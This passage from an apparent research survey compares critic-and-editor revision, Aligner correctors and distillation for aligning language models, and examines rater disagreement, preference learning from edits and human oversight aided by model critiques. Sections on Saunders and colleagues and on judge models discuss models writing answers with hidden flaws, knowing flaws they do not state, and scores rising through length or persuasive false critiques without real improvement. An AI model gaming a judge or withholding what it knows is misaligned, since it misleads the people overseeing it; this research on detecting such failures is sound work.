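Aligner's corrections can also train the drafting model. In one experiment, each original answer and its correction formed a preference pair for three rounds of RLHF or DPO. Alpaca became safer and more helpful, whereas three rounds on the original preference data made it more helpful but left it unsafe. After training, the drafting model can be used without Aligner.

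### Distilling the critic and editor

HelpSteer3 comes closest to directly comparing running a critic and editor with training on their output. Wang and colleagues used a scaled-up version of their system, with several drafts and many critiques, to answer 22,644 prompts. They then fine-tuned models to write the final answers directly. The table gives Arena Hard scores for Nemotron, the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the drafts.

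| System | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Nemotron alone | 85.0 |
| With the critic and editor, run once | 87.0 |
| Distilled Nemotron alone | 88.4 |
| Best of 16 answers, no editing | 88.5 |
| Critic and editor, scaled up | 91.0 |
| The same, with a newer selection model | 92.7 |

The distilled model does slightly better than the pair run once, although the margins of error overlap, and it generates only one answer. It kept roughly half of the scaled system's gain over plain Nemotron. Distillation beat the single run because it imitated a system that used more compute and had a reward model pick the best of several answers. That selection may account for the advantage, because picking the best of 16 answers scores 88.5 without a critic or editor. Training Nemotron on those selected answers would have shown whether critiques and edits add anything to distillation, but Wang and colleagues don't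 report such a test.

Other models gained far more. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 after distillation, compared with 74.8 when the critic and editor corrected its answers once. But the answers it was trained on began as drafts by Nemotron, which scores 85.0 on its own. Matching Nemotron's score would account for 22.6 of the 26.4 points gained. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.3 to 55.5 after the same distillation, and its answers became two and a half times as long.

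Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem because the same small actor wrote the drafts, made the revisions and learned from them. With all four critics, the actor's first drafts after one round of DPO scored higher than its revisions from before training. A judge had discarded revisions that were no better than their drafts, which helps explain why the actor did better alone than it had with a critic.

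### What each approach costs

| | Critic and editor | Aligner | Training on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's answers | The model's answers | The model's weights, or a service that fine-tunes it |
| Cost per answer | About 4 times the tokens when run once; at least 16 times, and about twice the latency, when scaled up | One extra answer from a smaller model | None beyond the answer itself |
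| When values change | Change the critic's prompt, or retrain the critic and perhaps the editor | Collect new corrections and retrain the corrector | Make new revisions and retrain the model |
| What a reader can inspect | Draft, critique and revision | Draft and revision | The answer, and the training data if it is public |
| If someone removes the corrector | The original faults return | The original faults return | The model keeps what it learned |

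The figure of 4 is an estimate. A single run in HelpSteer3 produces a draft of about 2,200 characters, ten critiques and a revision of about 2,600 characters. If the critiques are as long as the human comments they imitate, about 440 characters each, the total is about 9,200 characters.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the scaled system uses about 16 times the tokens of a single answer, but that seems to count only its eight drafts and eight revisions. The critic also wrote 64 critiques of each draft to get 16 useful ones. At 440 characters each, those 64 critiques are together as long as almost 13 answers. With eight drafts, the true figure is probably closer to 100 times. The system therefore used much more computation than choosing among 16 unedited answers, which makes its 2.5-point lead over that method less impressive. Wang and colleagues inferred the latency rather than measuring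 it. They reason that a user waits only as long as it takes to generate about two full answers, because the drafts can run in parallel, as can the critiques and the revisions. That is true only if enough processors are free.

The Aligner paper estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11 times the resources of training the paper's 7-billion-parameter corrector, and that RLHF takes 22 times. Training the model would soon save money for an organization that answers millions of questions, but one that answers few might never recover the expense.

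Values are easiest to change when a prompted model writes the critiques. Bai and colleagues could change the aim of their system by rewriting a principle, without collecting new human labels for harm. But the new principle affects a trained model only after the model generates new revisions and is retrained. Retraining can also have side effects, such as the forgetting in Yao and colleagues' summarizer. After too much reinforcement, some of Bai and colleagues' models told people who had sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". An operator with a separate corrector could undo such a change by restoring the corrector's previous version.

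A readable critique is less of an advantage than the table suggests, because it may not explain the revision that follows it. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the largest model's critiques were often wrong even when the revision was an improvement. Comparing the draft with the revision is a more reliable way to find out what the editor did, and this is also possible with Aligner.

Removing the corrector matters most when a developer releases the drafting model's weights, because anyone can then run that model by itself. A company can also bypass the corrector by accident, for instance by sending some requests straight to the drafting model to save time. Training the drafting model protects against both, although further training can change it again.

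None of the studies discussed so far directly compares a critic and editor pair like DeFacto's with Second Thoughts. DeFacto's data would make this comparison possible, since its drafts and human edits could supply the chains of edits and its instructions could supply the critiques. The comparison would show which method revises better, but not whether either improves a model's first answers.

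## Whether better revisions amount to alignment with human values

A method that revises well makes texts better by some standard. To call the result alignment with human values takes a further argument, which has four premises:

1. People can say what is wrong with a text.
2. A critic can learn to say it too.
3. An editor can make the change that the critique asks for.
4. The score that goes up measures the value itself, not a stand-in for it.

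For the iguana summary, all four are plausible. An annotator found the unsupported name, a critic could learn to find such names, an editor could delete this one, and anyone can check the result against the article. Values are harder because people disagree about them and have no article to check them against.

### Two readers of one summary

DeFacto includes a court report summarized as "Two teenage girls have appeared in court accused of murdering a woman." One reader might think a summary shouldn't draw attention to the youth of defendants whom no court has convicted, and want "two people" instead. Another might think their youth is the most important fact in the story and want the exact ages. Each reader can say precisely what is wrong with the summary, and if the article gives the girls' ages, it supports both revisions. An editor could follow either instruction, but no revision would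 satisfy both readers.

Training on preference pairs doesn't resolve this disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the version without ages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward that predicts this split is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with $\beta$ at 0.1, that difference changes the ratio between the two versions' probabilities by a factor of

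$$e^{\log(0.6/0.4)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

A model that used to write both versions equally often would now write the majority's version about 98% of the time. If the annotators split evenly, both versions get the same reward, and the model is trained to treat them as equally good even though every annotator thought the choice mattered.

Experts also disagree about what is wrong with a text. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. For each edit, the writer marked the faulty words and chose one of seven categories, such as cliché or purple prose. Three writers worked on the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they marked had an overlap score of 0.57, where 1 would mean that everything one writer marked was also marked by another.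 When the categories also had to match, the score fell to 0.23.

All three writers marked a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, but one of them shortened it to "The numbers stared back" while the other replaced it with a livelier image of numbers "barreling over one another". The third called it redundant and deleted it. A critic that learned from these writers could flag the phrase with some confidence, but would have much less evidence for explaining what was wrong with it.

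The writers also differed on how good the unedited paragraphs were. One writer's median score was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2. Chakrabarty and colleagues rescaled each writer's scores before comparing the three models. This is a standard way to remove differences in strictness, but it also removes any real disagreement about whether this kind of writing is good.

But people can agree that a revision beats the draft without agreeing on which revision is best. When 12 of the writers ranked versions of paragraphs they had not worked on, they put another writer's edit first 65% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues count the variety among the edits as an advantage because it keeps the results from all sounding the same. This argument works well when the fault is a cliché, since several different replacements can improve the text. It doesn't work for the court summary, where each reader's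 improvement makes the text worse for the other.

### The politics of the raters

Ruibo Liu and colleagues checked whether ratings of Second Thoughts depended on who gave them. They fitted a linear regression to the alignment ratings from their 297 raters. The predictors were gender, race, education, age, income, party affiliation, and how important the rater thought it was for machine-written text to align with shared human values.

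Party affiliation ran from 1 (Democrat) to 7 (Republican). With each step towards Republican, ratings were 0.16 points lower for Second Thoughts with value modeling and 0.12 points lower for the version with adversarial imitation, both with a standard error of 0.05. Over the six steps from 1 to 7, the predicted difference is 0.96 points for value modeling and 0.72 for adversarial imitation. On Moral Stories, the version with value modeling led DExperts by 0.38 points and InstructGPT by 0.65. The estimated gap between the most Democratic and most Republican raters is therefore larger than the gaps between these systems, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.3.

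Raters who cared more about alignment gave higher ratings, by 0.15 to 0.19 for each point on a seven-point scale. None of the other predictors was significant. All seven together explained only 11% to 14% of the variation in ratings.

Ruibo Liu and colleagues suggest that liberal raters may know such tasks better and therefore rate more generously, or that conservative raters may be more skeptical of using them to align text with human values. Both explanations concern attitudes to the technology, but the answers the datasets count as good may also fit liberal values better. The regression can't separate these explanations because it covers only ratings of Second Thoughts. The same people's ratings of other systems could help. If Republicans rated every system lower, general skepticism would be the more likely cause. If they marked down mainly the systems that best reproduce the datasets'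 good answers, the more likely cause would be the values in those answers.

None of this changes the ranking of the systems, because answers from different systems were assigned to raters at random. But it does mean that an average rating of 4.85 measures alignment only as judged by the people who happened to take part. Ruibo Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these people may not represent the method's eventual users, and that the model would need retraining as values change. They also link the method to utilitarian ethics, in which people choose the actions with the most positive impact on the most people. But the model learns the values of whoever decided which answers were good. The training doesn't measure anyone's welfare, and one of the three datasets draws on duty-based ethics.

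### What a filter for agreement removes

Datasets often drop the feedback that disagrees most with the rest. For each answer, HelpSteer3 kept only the three comments whose ratings were closest to each other. Dropping outliers makes sense when they are mistaken, but on a question of values an outlier may come from someone in a minority.

Suppose one person in five holds a minority view, and that people with that view rate a certain kind of answer one grade lower than everyone else. With five annotators per answer, the minority's comments survive only if at least three of the five hold that view. The probability is

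$$10 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8^2 + 5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058$$

so a view that 20% of people hold would shape the comments on about 6% of these answers. A view that 40% hold would do better, at 32%. But in both cases the three surviving comments come from the same side, so a critic that learns from them gets no sign that annotators disagreed.

The real filter is less severe than this, because it compares ratings of overall helpfulness, not the content of the comments. If the two readers of the court summary both rated it "mostly helpful", both of their comments could be kept. With no filter at all, the critic would also learn from careless comments. A better filter might treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about preferences. If a reader comments that the summary names the wrong court, someone can check the claim and drop the comment if it is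 false. A comment that the ages should be removed expresses what one reader wants, so disagreement is no reason to drop it. Checking factual claims still takes care, since DeFacto's annotators agreed only moderately on errors even with the article in front of them.

### Learning one user's wishes from edits

If readers want different things, a system could serve each of them separately. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework for this called PRELUDE. In round $t$, a user gives a writing assistant a context $x_t$, such as an article to summarize. The assistant writes $y_t$, and the user edits it into $y_t'$ before using it. The assistant's aim is to minimize the total editing over $T$ rounds,

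$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d(y_t, y_t')$$

where $d$ is the edit distance in tokens. PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits and that a short description, such as "bullet points", can capture it.

CIPHER is the method that infers these descriptions. In each round, it goes through the following steps:

1. Find the past contexts most similar to the new one.
2. Have a language model merge the preferences inferred for those contexts into one description.
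3. Write the response according to that description.
4. If the user changes more than a set amount, ask the language model what preference would explain the changes. Otherwise, keep the current description.
5. Store the description with the context for later rounds.

A critic usually writes its critique before the revision exists. CIPHER instead infers a description, similar to a critique, from the draft and its revision, then applies it to later drafts. The user can read and correct this description, and the language model's weights stay the same.

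The tests covered 200 rounds of summarizing and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 simulated a user with a different preference for each type of document, such as news articles retold as stories for young children and Wikipedia pages turned into bullet points. The table shows the total edit distance, with the best version of CIPHER for each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
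| One preference inferred from the early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Those reductions were 37% and 78% of what was possible, as measured by supplying the true preference. Using a single preference for every kind of document made the summaries worse than no learning. A single description for many users with different wishes would probably fail in the same way.

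The main weakness is the simulated user. GPT-4 both made the edits and inferred the preferences behind them, and its own edits may be easier for it to interpret than a person's. Gao and colleagues also ran a small check with people, in which seven evaluators, by majority vote, preferred CIPHER's summary to one based on past edits in 11 of 15 pairs. The win rate reported against the version with the true preference, 23.7%, doesn't match any whole number of wins out of 15. Three people also edited summaries themselves and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the model had the true preference. But the researchers had assigned them the preference to apply, so nobody in the study edited according to their own wishes.

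Edit distance is also only a stand-in for what a user cares about. Correcting which team won a football match may take one word, while turning a paragraph into bullet points changes most of the text. An assistant that minimizes edits therefore benefits more from learning the format than from naming the right winner, and an error the user doesn't notice adds nothing to the edit distance.

Even if personal preferences could be measured perfectly, they would settle only part of the problem. An email has one sender, who can decide how it should sound. A news site publishes one summary of a court case for everyone, so someone has to choose between readers who want different things. A user may also want something that conflicts with other people's values, such as a summary that leaves out anything that would embarrass the user's employer.

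### Complaints that users keep to themselves

CIPHER learns only from the changes users make. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) also records what users thought. Its 1,058 participants each chatted with one of 20 language models. They privately wrote 10,174 notes in total, giving their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the answers. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The participant privately noted that the answer felt generic and overlooked the conference the trip was for, but asked only for a structured breakdown in the next message.

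A judge model rated how fully users' messages covered their thoughts, from 1 for no overlap to 5 for full coverage. Messages scored 3.22 for the reasons behind them but only 2.00 for users' reactions to the previous answer. Three strong models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. Their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale.

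Even a strong model has trouble working out what a particular person dislikes. The test was hard because the models had not been trained on such notes and several different reactions could fit the same conversation. A model given many notes from the same user might do much better.

The *ThoughtTrace* team also used the notes to improve a model. They found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in users' thoughts but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. A model rewrote the unsatisfactory answers, and the team trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO to prefer each rewrite to the original. These are the scores on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style:

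| Training | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5 |
| Rewrites guided by messages in WildChat, another collection of conversations | 41.5 |
| Rewrites guided by messages in *ThoughtTrace* | 43.6 |
| Rewrites guided by thoughts in *ThoughtTrace* | 48.1 |

Thoughts outperformed messages by 4.5 points, but messages alone produced 21.1 of the 25.6 points gained. Thoughts also yielded more than twice as many answers to rewrite, so their advantage may come from the amount of training data as much as from what they contain. A comparison with 450 examples of each would separate these effects.

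For the question of values, the choice of test matters more, because Arena-Hard uses a judge model and prompts unrelated to the participants' complaints. Nobody asked the traveler whether the rewritten answer was better, so the experiment doesn't show that the rewrites, or the trained model, gave these users what they wanted.

### Critics that help people find flaws

A critic can also help by pointing out flaws that people would miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They were concerned that a model may learn to write answers that look good but contain hidden flaws if the people who rate its answers don't check them carefully.

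The researchers collected more than 6,000 questions about roughly 2,000 passages, each to be answered with a summary of one aspect of the text. One passage described a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The model's summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game. The researchers fine-tuned a single model to write such summaries, judge whether they had flaws, critique them, judge the critiques and revise the summaries, so the critic had access to whatever the summarizer had learned.

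In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or change. The model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest. For each question, one person wrote a summary with a deliberately hidden flaw and recorded what the flaw was. That person later checked which labelers had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

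| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries criticized | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The figures for hidden flaws are the most informative, because people could have criticized more summaries just by accepting whatever the model suggested. With assistance, the share of hidden flaws that people found rose by two thirds, but they still missed more than half. The shares with and without assistance each have a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

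False criticisms also became more common with assistance. If 73% of the criticisms without assistance were valid, people made about 0.23 invalid ones per misleading summary, compared with about 0.39 with assistance. They gained about two valid criticisms for each additional invalid one. Most of the extra criticisms across the experiment were minor, and many only noted an omission. The model had also learned from critiques by people in the same group of labelers, so its critiques may partly have reminded them of faults their colleagues would have found.

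The critiques helped less with revision. Human labelers rated the model's critiques as less helpful than critiques written by people. Revisions based on a critique seemed better than revisions without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. Writing eight revisions without a critique and choosing the best may have worked even better.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

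Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques express everything it can detect. They had the model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they took the one with the lower estimate. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how severe and valid the critiques were, and they took the answer with the less serious flaw. The gap is the difference in quality between the chosen answers:

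$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{detection}} - Q_{\text{critique}}$$

If the gap is positive, the model's estimates contain information about quality that its critiques leave out.

For summaries, the gap was positive and did not shrink as the models became more capable, even though choosing by critique had the advantage of a person who could reject invalid critiques. On artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and for questions about a text.

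Saunders and colleagues take the result for summaries to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. They also give a less interesting explanation, which is that the model may estimate the chance of a flaw by recognizing a style associated with labelers whose summaries attract more criticism. That estimate would be useful even if the model had not identified any particular flaw, and training could not make it name one.

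Results from 2025 are also mixed. Xi and colleagues trained critics of mathematical answers, which improved far more at detecting wrong answers than at getting them corrected. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the reverse with factual errors in summaries, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet could describe errors that it would have missed in a yes-or-no verdict.

On the writers' paragraphs, critics agreed with writers almost as well as writers agreed with each other. Given a few examples, the best models marked passages whose overlap with a writer's was 0.46, compared with 0.57 between writers. When the category also had to match, the best model scored 0.21 and the writers 0.23. The category result is only modestly impressive because the writers rarely agreed on categories, but a critic can hardly be expected to predict a writer's reasons better than another professional can.

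### Rewriting a passage that everyone dislikes

An editor can fail to use clear feedback, as *Feedback Friction* found for questions with known answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the same problem in creative writing. A model rewrote passages that either a professional writer or a model had marked as faulty. Writers then ranked the model's version, the unedited paragraph and a professional's edit without knowing which was which. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

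| Who marked the faulty passages | Unedited | Rewritten by a model | Edited by a writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer | 2.47 | 1.99 | 1.53 |
| A model | 2.55 | 1.99 | 1.47 |

The model's revisions ranked clearly above the drafts and clearly below the writers' edits. Having a professional mark the passages made no difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting, not detection, limits the quality of the result. The two rows cover different paragraphs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The marks also contained only a passage and a category. A written critique explaining what the passage should achieve might have helped more.

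Some faults require the editor to add something that is not in the text. One model-written passage mentioned "unsaid words that floated between them". The writer who edited it made up the missing detail, that the woman "hadn't told them her boyfriend was black". A critic's complaint that the original was vague would be correct but would not supply this detail. The models were good at simplifying overwritten sentences and mostly poor at adding specific details. Many criticisms about values may be similar. A critic might rightly call an answer condescending, but the editor would still have to know what this particular reader would find respectful.

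### Judge models as a stand-in

Even if the critic and editor both work well, their revisions still have to be evaluated, and many of the experiments described so far used a judge model to decide whether a revision was better. Random errors in its judgments mostly average out, but if it systematically favors something other than quality, training will increase whatever it favors.

Length is the best-known example. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) prompts its judge of summary critiques to consider accuracy and clarity and not to be influenced by length or order. Only a test can show whether this instruction works. Researchers could add empty sentences to one of two critiques and see whether the verdict changes. They can also correct the scores statistically. In *ThoughtTrace*, the gain from thought-guided rewrites was 23.3 points before adjusting for style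 and 25.6 after, so longer or more elaborately formatted answers don't seem to explain it.

Longer texts are sometimes better. In an early trial by Scheurer and colleagues, choosing the longest revision matched people's preferences better than the model's own choice did. But a model trained against a judge that rewards length can keep adding words after they have stopped helping.

A confident but false critique is harder to guard against. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a sound critique of a bad one. In their experiment, assisted labelers had the source text, yet 29% of their criticisms of misleading summaries were invalid. A judge model may also mistake a false critique for a sound one, which would reward the critic in training for being convincing. Kim and colleagues' TAIScore shows the judge the critique together with the revision.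 This makes it easier to check whether the two match, but a persuasive critique might also influence the judge's verdict on the revision. Pairing good revisions with false critiques would test for this.

*SummIt*, the ChatGPT loop, is the clearest measured case of reward rising without much improvement, since the judge's rating rose about ten times as much as the human ratings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which a judge often did not reward the repair of a fault because of other changes in the text.

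How much a score's imperfection matters depends on its correlation with the value it represents. If both are normally distributed and their correlation is $\rho$, an answer that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be only $\rho z$ standard deviations above the mean in what people value. Ruibo Liu and colleagues report that ROUGE-L, their automatic stand-in for alignment, had correlations with human ratings of 0.73 on Moral Stories, 0.69 on MIC and 0.55 on ETHICS. An ETHICS answer two standard deviations above the mean on ROUGE-L would therefore be, on average, about 1.1 above the mean in alignment. Training that exploits the difference between ROUGE-L and human ratings could reduce this further.

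These correlations apparently refer to individual answers. The average scores of the paper's ten systems on ETHICS correlate much better, at about 0.93, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out in the averages. A stand-in can thus rank systems well but judge a single revision poorly, which matters because a critic or editor in training gets its reward from single texts. The same caution applies to the 98.6% correlation with human preference that *ThoughtTrace* cites for Arena-Hard, which compares rankings of whole models.

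People aren't a perfect measure either. Without help, the labelers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment missed 73% of the hidden flaws, so a model that imitated their judgments would miss the same kinds of flaws. A judge that checks specific claims may well be more accurate than a hurried person. The best way to find out is to plant a known fault, as both Saunders's and Don-Yehiya's teams did, and see who notices. This works when everyone would recognize the fault once someone pointed it out.

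### What a source can settle

Factual consistency meets that condition. When two people disagree about whether an article mentions Planet Earth II, they can settle it by rereading the article. This is why Peisakhovsky and colleagues could correct DeFacto's labels. A revision that removes more errors than it adds therefore comes closer to one thing people value, a summary they can trust to reflect its source, and experiments can measure how much closer.

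Some moral judgments are nearly as firm. Few people would defend Sally for taking her mother's bracelet, so a rater who prefers the version in which she asks for it probably agrees with most people. The ETHICS example about moving a couch is less clear, because a valid excuse and an offer to help can both be good answers. The two readers of the court summary would still want opposite revisions even if they agreed on every fact in the article.

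Saunders and colleagues recognize this limit. They write that on subjective tasks it may be impossible to produce an answer that nobody can criticize, unless someone specifies how to resolve the disagreements. They also suggest that critics could be useful without consensus, because a strong critic could list the possible criticisms and each reader could pick the ones that matter to them. For the court summary, it could point out that mentioning the girls' youth may prejudice readers against them, and that leaving it out hides a fact many readers would consider essential. An editor at the news site would then know both objections when choosing, and could explain the choice to both readers.

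The resulting summary would reflect that person's decision about whose wishes to follow. A fairly simple experiment could test whether it reflects anyone else's values. Researchers could recruit people on both sides of a disagreement, have them compare drafts and revisions without knowing which is which, and report each group's verdicts separately, because a single average could hide that a revision pleased one group but made the text worse for the other.
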